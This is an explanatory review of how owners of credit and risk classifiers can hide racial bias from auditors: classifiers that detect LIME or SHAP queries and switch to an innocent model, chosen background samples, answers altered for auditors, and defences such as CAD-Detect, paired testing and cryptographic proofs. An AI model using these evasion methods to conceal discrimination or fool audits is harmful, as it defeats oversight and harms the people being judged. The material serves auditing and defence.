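Suppose $k=5$ and LIME has made a noisy copy of an African-American defendant's record. Four of the copy's neighbours are rated high risk, the furthest at a distance of 3, and one is rated low risk, at a distance of 6. If the biased model predicts "high risk", the score is 6/(3+6), or 0.67. If the innocent model predicts "low risk", the score is 3/(6+3), or 0.33.

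The score does not depend on how many neighbours received each answer. If the single low-risk neighbour were at a distance of 1, "low risk" would score 3/(1+3), or 0.75, although four of the five neighbours received a different answer. Carmichael and Scheirer also tried other summaries of the distances, such as the mean, and found that they made little difference to how well the test separated models with a switch from those without one.

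### CAD-Detect

One surprising answer proves little, so CAD-Detect compares many. The auditor uses 90% of the real cases as the reference set and holds back the rest. The explainer generates its usual queries from the held-back cases, and KNN-CAD scores the model's answers both to those cases and to the queries. CAD-Detect then draws the cumulative distribution of each set of scores and subtracts the area under the curve for real cases from the area under the curve for queries. For scores between 0 and 1, this area equals 1 minus the average score, so the result is simply

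$$\Delta=\text{average score of real cases}-\text{average score of queries}.$$

CAD-Detect reports a hidden switch if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold. The table gives $\Delta$ for the biased model on its own and for the scaffolded classifier built around it. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for an innocent model with one unrelated feature and the second is for an innocent model with two.

| Data set | LIME, no switch | LIME, switch | SHAP, no switch | SHAP, switch |
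|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

With SHAP's queries, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 caught every scaffolded classifier and raised no false alarms. With LIME's queries, only thresholds from 0.11 to 0.12 did.

LIME's range is narrow because its queries produce surprising answers even when there is no switch. The biased COMPAS model uses only race, while KNN-CAD measures distance over all the columns. When LIME adds noise to every column, the nearest real defendants may be of another race, so the model's answer differs from its answers for them even though it is applying the same rule. This happens less often with SHAP because its spliced inputs stay closer to real data.

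The upper end of LIME's range comes from Communities and Crime. With a hundred noisy columns, a perturbed copy is probably about equally far from most real communities, so its nearest neighbours are a poor guide to what the biased model would have predicted. This makes the innocent model's predictions hard to spot.

### An auditor who does not know the threshold

Carmichael and Scheirer found the threshold range of 0.11 to 0.12 by running the test on models whose status they knew. An auditor facing one unknown model has no such models for comparison. With LIME's queries, the test would wrongly flag the unswitched model on all three data sets at a threshold of 0.05, and would miss both scaffolded classifiers on Communities and Crime at 0.15.

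Even with the right threshold, a single audit could easily give the wrong answer. Over ten repetitions, $\Delta$ had a standard deviation of about 0.01 both for the unswitched COMPAS model (average 0.11) and for the scaffolded classifiers on Communities and Crime (average 0.12). If $\Delta$ is normally distributed, a threshold of 0.115 would wrongly flag the COMPAS model about three times in ten and miss the scaffolded classifiers about as often. More queries are unlikely to help much, since the variation on COMPAS stopped shrinking noticeably beyond about 1,000 queries.

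A test with such error rates is still worth running. In the earlier invented example, where every owner of a biased model concealed the bias, 760 fair models and 180 biased ones passed the explainer's test. If CAD-Detect misclassified 30% of each group, it would clear 532 fair models and 54 biased ones, reducing the chance that a cleared model is biased from 19% to about 9%. But it would also flag 228 fair models and 126 biased ones, so nearly two thirds of the flagged models would be fair.

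A separate threshold for each kind of data would work better. On COMPAS, any threshold between about 0.15 and 0.25 would comfortably separate 0.11 from 0.30. The auditor could choose each threshold by training ordinary models on similar data and measuring their scores. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) suggest calibrating a related test this way. Their test counts how often a platform's answers differ from the correct labels in a data set the auditor holds. Honest models scored from about 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the data and the type of model, so an auditor should train several types.

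The size of the bias matters as well. Suppose the detector never mistakes a real case for a query, so that the scaffolded classifier $e$ and the biased model $f$ agree on every real case. Their scores can then differ only on queries that they answer differently, and by at most 1 on each. Hence

$$\Delta(e)\le\Delta(f)+\text{share of queries on which } e \text{ and } f \text{ differ}.$$

In the experiments the two models disagreed often, because one used only the sensitive feature and the other ignored it. A lender might instead use race to decide only a few close cases. If the switch changed 2% of the answers to queries, $\Delta$ could rise by at most 0.02. For German Credit under LIME, that would raise it from 0.07 to at most 0.09, still below the threshold. CAD-Detect is therefore weakest against modest bias, which a simple comparison of decisions by race is also least likely to expose.

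### Repairing the explanation

CAD-Defend uses the same scores to recover a faithful explanation. The explainer generates its queries for a case, KNN-CAD scores the answers, and CAD-Defend discards every query that scores below a cut-off. It generates replacements until it has the full number, and LIME or SHAP then computes the explanation as usual. If too few queries pass, the auditor can lower the cut-off or limit the number of rounds.

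Carmichael and Scheirer judged the repair by their measure of how well an explanation's ranking matches the features the classifier used. For LIME on COMPAS with two unrelated features, CAD-Defend raised this score from 0.10 to 0.31, the same as without scaffolding. For SHAP on German Credit, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.27, slightly above the 0.24 measured without scaffolding. The repair was incomplete for LIME on Communities and Crime with one unrelated feature, where the sensitive feature appeared more often in second place but not in first.

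CAD-Defend filters queries by their answers. Most of the answers it keeps agree with those of nearby real cases, whichever model produced them, so the explanation partly describes the nearest-neighbour model. On Communities and Crime, filtering raised SHAP's measure for the unswitched model from 0.08 to 0.20 and lowered LIME's from 0.21 to 0.16. An auditor who compares filtered explanations with ordinary ones should therefore expect some change even when a model has no switch.

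Another way to look for a switch is to compare two explanations of the same model. Baniecki and Biecek describe a version of LIME that keeps its queries within constraints, and report that differences between its explanations and ordinary ones can reveal a classifier's hidden discriminatory bias. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, experts must write those constraints by hand, and the data must be discrete.

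**Multiplying LIME and SHAP.** Chauhan and colleagues tried a simpler repair, a combined score called SHLIME that multiplies each feature's LIME and SHAP values. They hoped the product would combine the strengths of both explainers, and rejected a weighted average because it would lose information when the two disagree strongly.

Multiplying the LIME and SHAP values can hide a sensitive feature from an auditor, however. If LIME gives race 0.0 and SHAP gives it 0.5, the product is 0, so an owner who completely fools one explainer also cancels the other's correct result. The auditor would do better to put the two values on a common scale and take the larger.

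Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited by the lack of a detector trained against SHLIME, and that every variant of the score would need its own detector. A combined detector like Mia and Pritom's might already fool SHLIME, since multiplying two misleading scores would not reveal a hidden feature.

### Later tests and informed owners

Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, ran CAD-Detect on neural networks trained on the three usual data sets and a fourth containing online payments. With a threshold of about 0.11, it flagged the switching model on all four, with values of $\Delta$ between 0.19 and 0.22. The models they scored that had no switch stayed below 0.03. The gap between the two groups is much wider than the one Carmichael and Scheirer found with LIME. But Kumar and Kasyap give no scores for their ordinary models, trained on untampered data,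 so their results don't show how often CAD-Detect would flag an honest owner's model.

Passing CAD-Detect is evidence only that a model has no switch. The models it did not flag were far from fair. In the COMPAS version, Kumar and Kasyap had tampered with the training data so that the network predicted reoffending whenever race was set to African-American. The network used race openly and consistently, and scored 0.003. Kumar and Kasyap also show that an owner can train a single network, with no switch, to hide such a dependence from some explainers. CAD-Detect did not flag those networks either.

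Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied false answers that are harder to detect. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The substitute input was as close as possible to the real one, but had the opposite prediction with similar confidence. They then used a second network to distinguish the false responses from the honest ones. Given only yes/no answers, it did no better than chance at any number of queries or network size tested. Its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one, stayed at about 0.50. Access to the model's raw score and hidden layers raised this to roughly 0.69 on average.

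KNN-CAD also receives only yes/no answers, but its task is easier because it has the same model's answers to nearby real cases for comparison. The network in the experiment judged one response at a time, from a model it had not been trained on. Goyal and colleagues remark that their network would have had to learn the audited model itself, and KNN-CAD does this crudely with its reference set. The test therefore depends heavily on the reference answers being genuine.

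An owner who knows the test might falsify those too. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if the set of models an auditor would accept as honest overlaps with the set that would look fair, an owner who knows both sets can always appear honest and fair by answering as a model in the overlap would. They add that this weakness affects tests that use queries to the audited model to define honest behaviour, since the owner has seen those queries. KNN-CAD builds its reference set this way. A platform that recognised the auditor's account could give the innocent model's answer to every input, real or perturbed, and CAD-Detect would find no conflict.

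Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend that auditors keep a private set of labelled cases. They simulated audits with up to 5,000 such cases in four settings. The bias an owner could hide shrank to zero in only one, where the model decided whether celebrities in photographs were smiling. In the other three, including the two where models predicted employment from census data, some bias stayed hidden however many cases the auditor used. Honest models make more mistakes on harder tasks, so the auditor must tolerate more wrong answers, and a dishonest owner can use that tolerance to hide bias.

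Carmichael and Scheirer suggest mixing queries about different people to counter a provider that searches its logs for runs of similar queries. They did not test an owner who switches only occasionally, and they cite earlier work showing that rare manipulation can be hard to detect. Occasional switching would leave race visible in most explanations, so it would be more useful to an owner who wants to mislead a few complainants than to one who faces a full audit.

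### Inconsistent or deceptive?

A high $\Delta$ shows that a model's answers to queries fit poorly with its answers to real cases, but not why. A lender might refuse everyone with an income below a fixed line, and the refusal of an applicant just under the line would conflict with the approval of neighbours just above it. Hooker and Mentch's random forest, which behaved strangely where it had no data, could also raise $\Delta$ although nobody designed it to deceive.

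Even a deliberate switch can have an innocent purpose. Carmichael and Scheirer mention privacy and protection against model extraction, in which someone copies a model by sending it many queries. A company worried about copying might well give less informative answers to odd inputs.

Tests for other kinds of fairwashing have the same difficulty. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses a check that compares how well a surrogate model offered as an explanation imitates the real model for different groups. A large difference can suggest manipulation, but any imperfect surrogate will show some difference.

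The repaired explanation can help distinguish a deliberate switch from careless extrapolation. If race ranks near the bottom of the ordinary explanation and rises to the top once CAD-Defend removes the surprising answers, those answers were hiding race in particular, which careless extrapolation would do only by coincidence. If the ranking hardly changes, the inconsistency probably has little to do with race. An auditor could also ask the owner to explain the conflicting answers and check whether the owner's account predicts the model's behaviour on new queries.

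None of this establishes intent, which depends on what the owner knew and recorded. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that a developer who manipulates a model's parameters can document the change as "post-processing", which may be less likely to bring a penalty than falsified outputs. An owner could similarly describe a detector as a filter for invalid inputs. The auditor would then have to ask why the filter sends rejected inputs to a model that ignores race instead of returning an error.

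## Real decisions, samples and access to the model

The owner of a scaffolded classifier benefits from it only if it discriminates against real people. An auditor can therefore check the decisions it makes about them for discrimination. The detector can't hide this discrimination without changing the decisions themselves, such as who gets a loan.

### Decisions by group

The simplest check is a table of outcomes for each group. Scaffolding hardly weakens the racial pattern in Slack and colleagues' COMPAS experiment. If the 9% of cases on which the SHAP version departed from the biased model were spread evenly across both groups, about 9% of African-American defendants and 91% of the others would get the favourable rating, a ratio of 0.1. On the same assumption, even the Communities and Crime version, with a fidelity of only 75%, would have a ratio of 0.33. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active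 Fairness Auditing*, quote a US guideline that the selection rate for any racial or ethnic group or sex should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate, and both ratios are well below that.

The table uses no artificial inputs, so a detector has nothing to recognise. But the auditor needs real records that include each person's group, and needs many of them to measure a small gap. With 200 people per group and approval rates near one half, chance alone can move the measured gap by 10 percentage points in either direction. Measuring it to within one point takes about 19,000 people per group.

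A gap also doesn't show what caused it. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) simulates hiring for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. In the simulated data, sex influences height, both influence muscle mass, and employers hire on height and muscle mass alone. Any accurate model will hire men and women at different rates, whether or not it uses the sex column.

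Equal outcomes across groups don't prove that a model treats them equally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes two loan applicants who are identical except for their group. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income.

### Pairs of applicants

Paired testing checks whether a feature causes a decision. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a model to a nightclub bouncer. To find out whether a bouncer discriminates, associations send testers who differ only in, say, skin colour. An auditor can test a model the same way by submitting two applications that are identical except for the forbidden feature. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applications an incoherent pair if they get different answers, and prove that a model uses a forbidden feature if and only if at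 least one incoherent pair exists.

They also relate these pairs to the outcome ratio. Let $p$ be the approval rate for the favoured member of each pair and $\alpha$ the other member's rate divided by $p$. If the model never approves the disadvantaged member alone, the share of incoherent pairs is

$$p\,(1-\alpha).$$

With $p=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.8$, one pair in ten is incoherent, so 44 pairs give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the gap in the outcome table came entirely from income, no pair would be incoherent, because the two members of each pair would have the same income.

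Real models can be much harder to catch. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data, with an average accuracy of 77%. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner as forbidden features. They then took 50 applicants and replaced each one's forbidden values with those of each of the other 49 in turn, which produced 2,450 altered profiles per network. The table shows how often the answer changed. If a share $q$ of pairs is incoherent, a tester must check $\ln 0.01/\ln(1-q)$ pairs to have a 99% chance of finding one.

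| Feature changed | Answers that changed | Pairs needed by the formula | Pairs needed according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 490 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 368 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

The paper's figures for how many pairs the test needs don't follow from its rates. The number is higher for employment than for age, although employment changed the answer more often. By either count, an individual applicant can't realistically run the test, especially if the provider limits queries, but a regulator probably could.

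Replacing one forbidden feature at a time with a random value changed the answer more often, in 8.09% of cases. But Le Merrer and Trédan warn that a provider may notice such artificial profiles. A scaffolded classifier makes this problem worse, because its detector can flag the altered application in a pair. The auditor then compares the biased model's answer to the original application with the innocent model's answer to the altered one.

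A control test can separate the effect of race from the effect of the detector. Suppose the biased model uses only race, the innocent model agrees with it half the time by chance, and the detector flags a share $t$ of the altered copies. Changing race then changes the answer in a share $1-t/2$ of the pairs. Changing a column that neither model uses changes the answer in a share $t/2$, provided the detector flags both kinds of copy at the same rate. The difference between the two shares is $1-t$. If the detector flags 30% of the copies, the shares are 85% and 15%, and race clearly matters. If it flags all of them, both shares are 50%, so the auditor learns nothing about race in particular but does learn that the model reverses half its decisions when an irrelevant column changes.

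A subtler bias would leave less evidence. If the biased and innocent models disagree on only 2% of cases, a detector that flags every copy makes 2% of the pairs incoherent, whichever feature the auditor changes. An honest model might produce just as many. In the best pairs, both applications describe people who could really apply, but closely related features make such pairs scarce.

Paired testing also misses a model that infers gender from other columns, because changing only the gender column doesn't affect its decisions. Changing the related columns as well would reveal the effect, but the two applications would then differ in several features, and the lender could attribute the result to a legitimate one.

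### A single explanation

A rejected applicant usually sees one decision and one explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that these can never establish that the provider is honest. After refusing an applicant, the provider can invent a second model that ignores the forbidden features but still refuses that applicant, and then explain this model instead of the one it used. The explanation fits both the applicant's details and the decision.

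There is always a model that uses only permitted features and refuses this applicant. It could, for example, refuse anyone with the applicant's permitted features and accept everyone else. Many less contrived models also refuse the applicant. Exactly half of all possible yes/no models that use only permitted features do so, because reversing every answer of a model that refuses the applicant gives one that accepts the applicant, and vice versa.

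With decision trees, the provider can produce the second model automatically. Suppose a lender requires men to have spent three years in a job and women ten. When a woman with five years applies, the provider deletes the question about gender and keeps only the branch she would have followed. The remaining tree correctly predicts that she will be refused for having worked less than ten years.

The woman could expose the deception by comparing her loan decision with that of a man with five years in his job who got the loan. Neither customer could expose it alone. Checking every possible input would always expose it, but no auditor can do that for a model with many features.

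*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) cites Article 86 of the EU's AI Act as a basis for explaining an automated loan refusal to the applicant. By Le Merrer and Trédan's argument, such an explanation is useful as evidence only if someone can compare it with other explanations or check how the provider produced it.

### Samples chosen by the owner

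An auditor who runs SHAP independently can still be misled by the comparison data the model's owner supplies. Laberge and colleagues describe an audit in which the company first discloses the model's outputs for everybody in two groups. The outputs differ between the groups, and the company attributes the gap to legitimate features. The auditor then uses SHAP to divide the gap among the features, explaining cases from one group against background data from the other. For privacy reasons, the company provides only a sample of each group, and it chooses the background sample to make the sensitive feature look unimportant.

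The company first computes $\Phi_s(z_j)$, the sensitive feature's average share when person $j$ is the only background case. It then looks for weights $\omega_j$ that minimise

$$\beta\sum_j \omega_j\,\Phi_s(z_j)+\lambda W,$$

where $\beta$ is 1 or −1, the sign of the sensitive feature's original share. $W$ measures how far the reweighted people's outputs differ from those of the whole group, and $\lambda$ sets how much the company cares about that difference. Finally, it draws the background sample with these weights.

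Suppose race's share is −0.30 when measured against half of the background people and −0.02 against the other half, but the model's outputs for the two halves are similar. A representative sample gives an average of −0.16. A sample with only 10% from the first half gives −0.048, and the model's outputs for that sample look normal. The method depends on the share varying between background people. If a model uses only race, or adds a fixed penalty for it, the share is the same against every background person, and no choice of sample can hide the model's use of race.

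Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks with samples of 200 people. The sensitive feature's share fell by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and on a data set of bank customers, and by about 50% on census data and on Communities and Crime. In one census example, gender had the most negative share before the attack and ranked sixth after it.

The auditor in these experiments used two statistical tests, one comparing the distribution of the sample's outputs with that of the whole group and the other comparing the averages. Together the tests wrongly flagged at most 5% of honest samples, as intended, but they consistently failed to detect the biased ones, partly because the company ran the same tests in advance and kept only weights that the tests caught less than 10% of the time. The tests also used only the model's outputs, because the auditor had no other data on the whole group. An auditor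 with everyone's ages and incomes could check whether the sample was typical in those ways too.

A search for a hidden switch would find nothing, because the model is unaltered. The auditor can fix the problem by drawing the sample at random from the full records, which requires access to those records and some assurance that they are complete.

### Answers prepared for the auditor

Outcome tables lose their value if the owner changes the answers it gives the auditor. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the results in Japan.

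A provider may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. If the audit uses 200 people from each group and the gap exceeds the permitted limit by 0.01, changing two of the 400 answers is enough. The auditor could include 50 people whose real decisions are already known, but this has only about a 22% chance of exposing the two changes.

The paper proposes hiding from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The provider must answer a much larger set of queries and fix those answers before the auditor retrieves a subset through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that conceals which entries someone reads. Suppose the 400 people are a random selection from 4,000, the limit is 0.10 and the true gap is 0.11. To be 95% sure of passing despite chance differences in the selection, the provider would have to change about 180 of the 4,000 answers. Checking the answers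 against the 50 known decisions would then expose the changes about 90% of the time.

The protocol hides from the owner which queries count, but the owner can still recognise a spliced input, whether or not the auditor reads the answer. Because SHAP relies on spliced inputs, the protocol protects a table of decisions about real people much better than a SHAP explanation.

The private set of labelled cases that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend can expose falsified answers only if its labels are unequal between groups. They show, under simplifying assumptions, that if the correct labels are perfectly equal between groups, making the answers fairer also brings them closer to the labels, so the auditor has no chance of detecting the manipulation.

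The company might also answer honestly and change the model afterwards. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate for every model the company could switch to without contradicting its earlier answers. A random sample doesn't guarantee this. If the auditor queries half of a group, the company may be able to change its decisions for the other half, which can move the gap by up to 0.5.

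Knowing the type of model helps an auditor choose queries. If a lender approves everyone above some income, and there are 1,000 possible incomes, the auditor can find the cutoff with ten queries by repeatedly halving the range. Those answers determine every other decision, so the lender can't change one without contradicting its answers. But *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* proves that if a company's models can fit any pattern of decisions, no way of choosing queries beats random sampling. Large modern models come close to fitting any pattern. The answers also fail to determine the other decisions if the owner declares a simple model but runs a scaffolded classifier.

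Ajarra and Basu extend this work to several groups and look for the kinds of people with the largest disparity, which could reveal biases that cancel out overall. Their audit still works if the provider starts falsifying answers when the measured disparity looks bad, as long as the chance of falsification stays below one half. Their method would correctly measure a scaffolded classifier's disparity on real cases, but it would not identify the cause of the disparity.

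### Weights, code and training data

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) considers black-box access the minimum an audit needs, and argues that the results of black-box access are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is true of a scaffolded classifier's answer to any particular input, but not of an explanation calculated from inputs that never occur in practice.

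Casper and colleagues argue for white-box access, which includes a model's weights and internal calculations, and for "outside-the-box" access to code, documentation, training data and internal test results. They object to black-box audits partly because the auditor can't study an input filter separately from the rest of the system. A detector of perturbed inputs is such a filter, and an auditor who finds it can run LIME or SHAP on the biased model alone.

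This kind of access undermines the assumption that nothing else in the audit would reveal the switch. With the training data, the auditor can also choose the background sample for SHAP, build realistic queries and look for the perturbed copies used to train a detector.

Access to the model and its code helps only if the auditor receives the system that makes the real decisions and has the time and skill to examine it. Bordt and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold for large systems. An owner might also train a single network to imitate the whole scaffolded classifier, so that the code contains no separate filter. The auditor could still study the network's internal calculations, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting them are imperfect.

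Owners object that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run their own analyses without copying the weights, supervised work on the owner's premises, and confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 expert inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

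### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can provide some of these assurances without revealing the model. The owner first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights that doesn't reveal them but would not match any other weights. A zero-knowledge proof can then convince someone that a calculation used the committed weights, without revealing them. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through the case of a bank that has to prove to an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model.

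Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply the idea to LIME. The owner commits to a model before any customer arrives. With each decision, the customer gets a LIME explanation and a proof that the owner calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model. Both sides contribute to the random numbers that generate LIME's copies, so the owner can't pick favourable copies. For small neural networks and 300 copies, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

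ExpProof would stop Le Merrer and Trédan's provider, who invents a model for each customer and explains that instead of the real one. But it would not stop a scaffolded classifier. The owner could commit to the whole classifier, including the detector, and ExpProof would then prove that a misleading LIME explanation was calculated correctly. Yadav and colleagues say ExpProof cannot prevent manipulation in which the model itself is corrupted. The owner must disclose the model's architecture, which would make a separate detector difficult to hide, but a network can also learn to treat perturbed inputs differently without one.

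Proofs about a model's fairness or accuracy can also mislead if the model's owner knows the audit data in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) showed that the owner can then construct training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit but fails elsewhere. In one experiment, a model had a certified accuracy of over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on new cases from the same source. Six of the nine published certification methods examined were at least partly vulnerable.

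The model has the same weights throughout, so a commitment to them doesn't help if the owner makes it after seeing the audit data. Luck and colleagues prove that certification is reliable if the test data are independent of both the model and its training data. So the owner should commit first, and the auditor should then draw fresh cases. If those cases are real, the auditor would get a trustworthy outcome table for the deployed model, even if that model is scaffolded. But this procedure would not make SHAP's spliced inputs look more like real people.

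### Who can demand access

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. Article 92 lets the Commission request access to such a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A bank's credit classifier is not a general-purpose model, so an auditor who suspects that it is scaffolded would need a different legal basis for requesting access.

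A legal requirement for audits can give auditors much less access than a power to inspect would. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Casper and colleagues note that calls for audits often don't specify the form of access. They also report that Google, while lobbying the EU on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. A scaffolded classifier is a counterexample to that claim if its detector is visible in the code.
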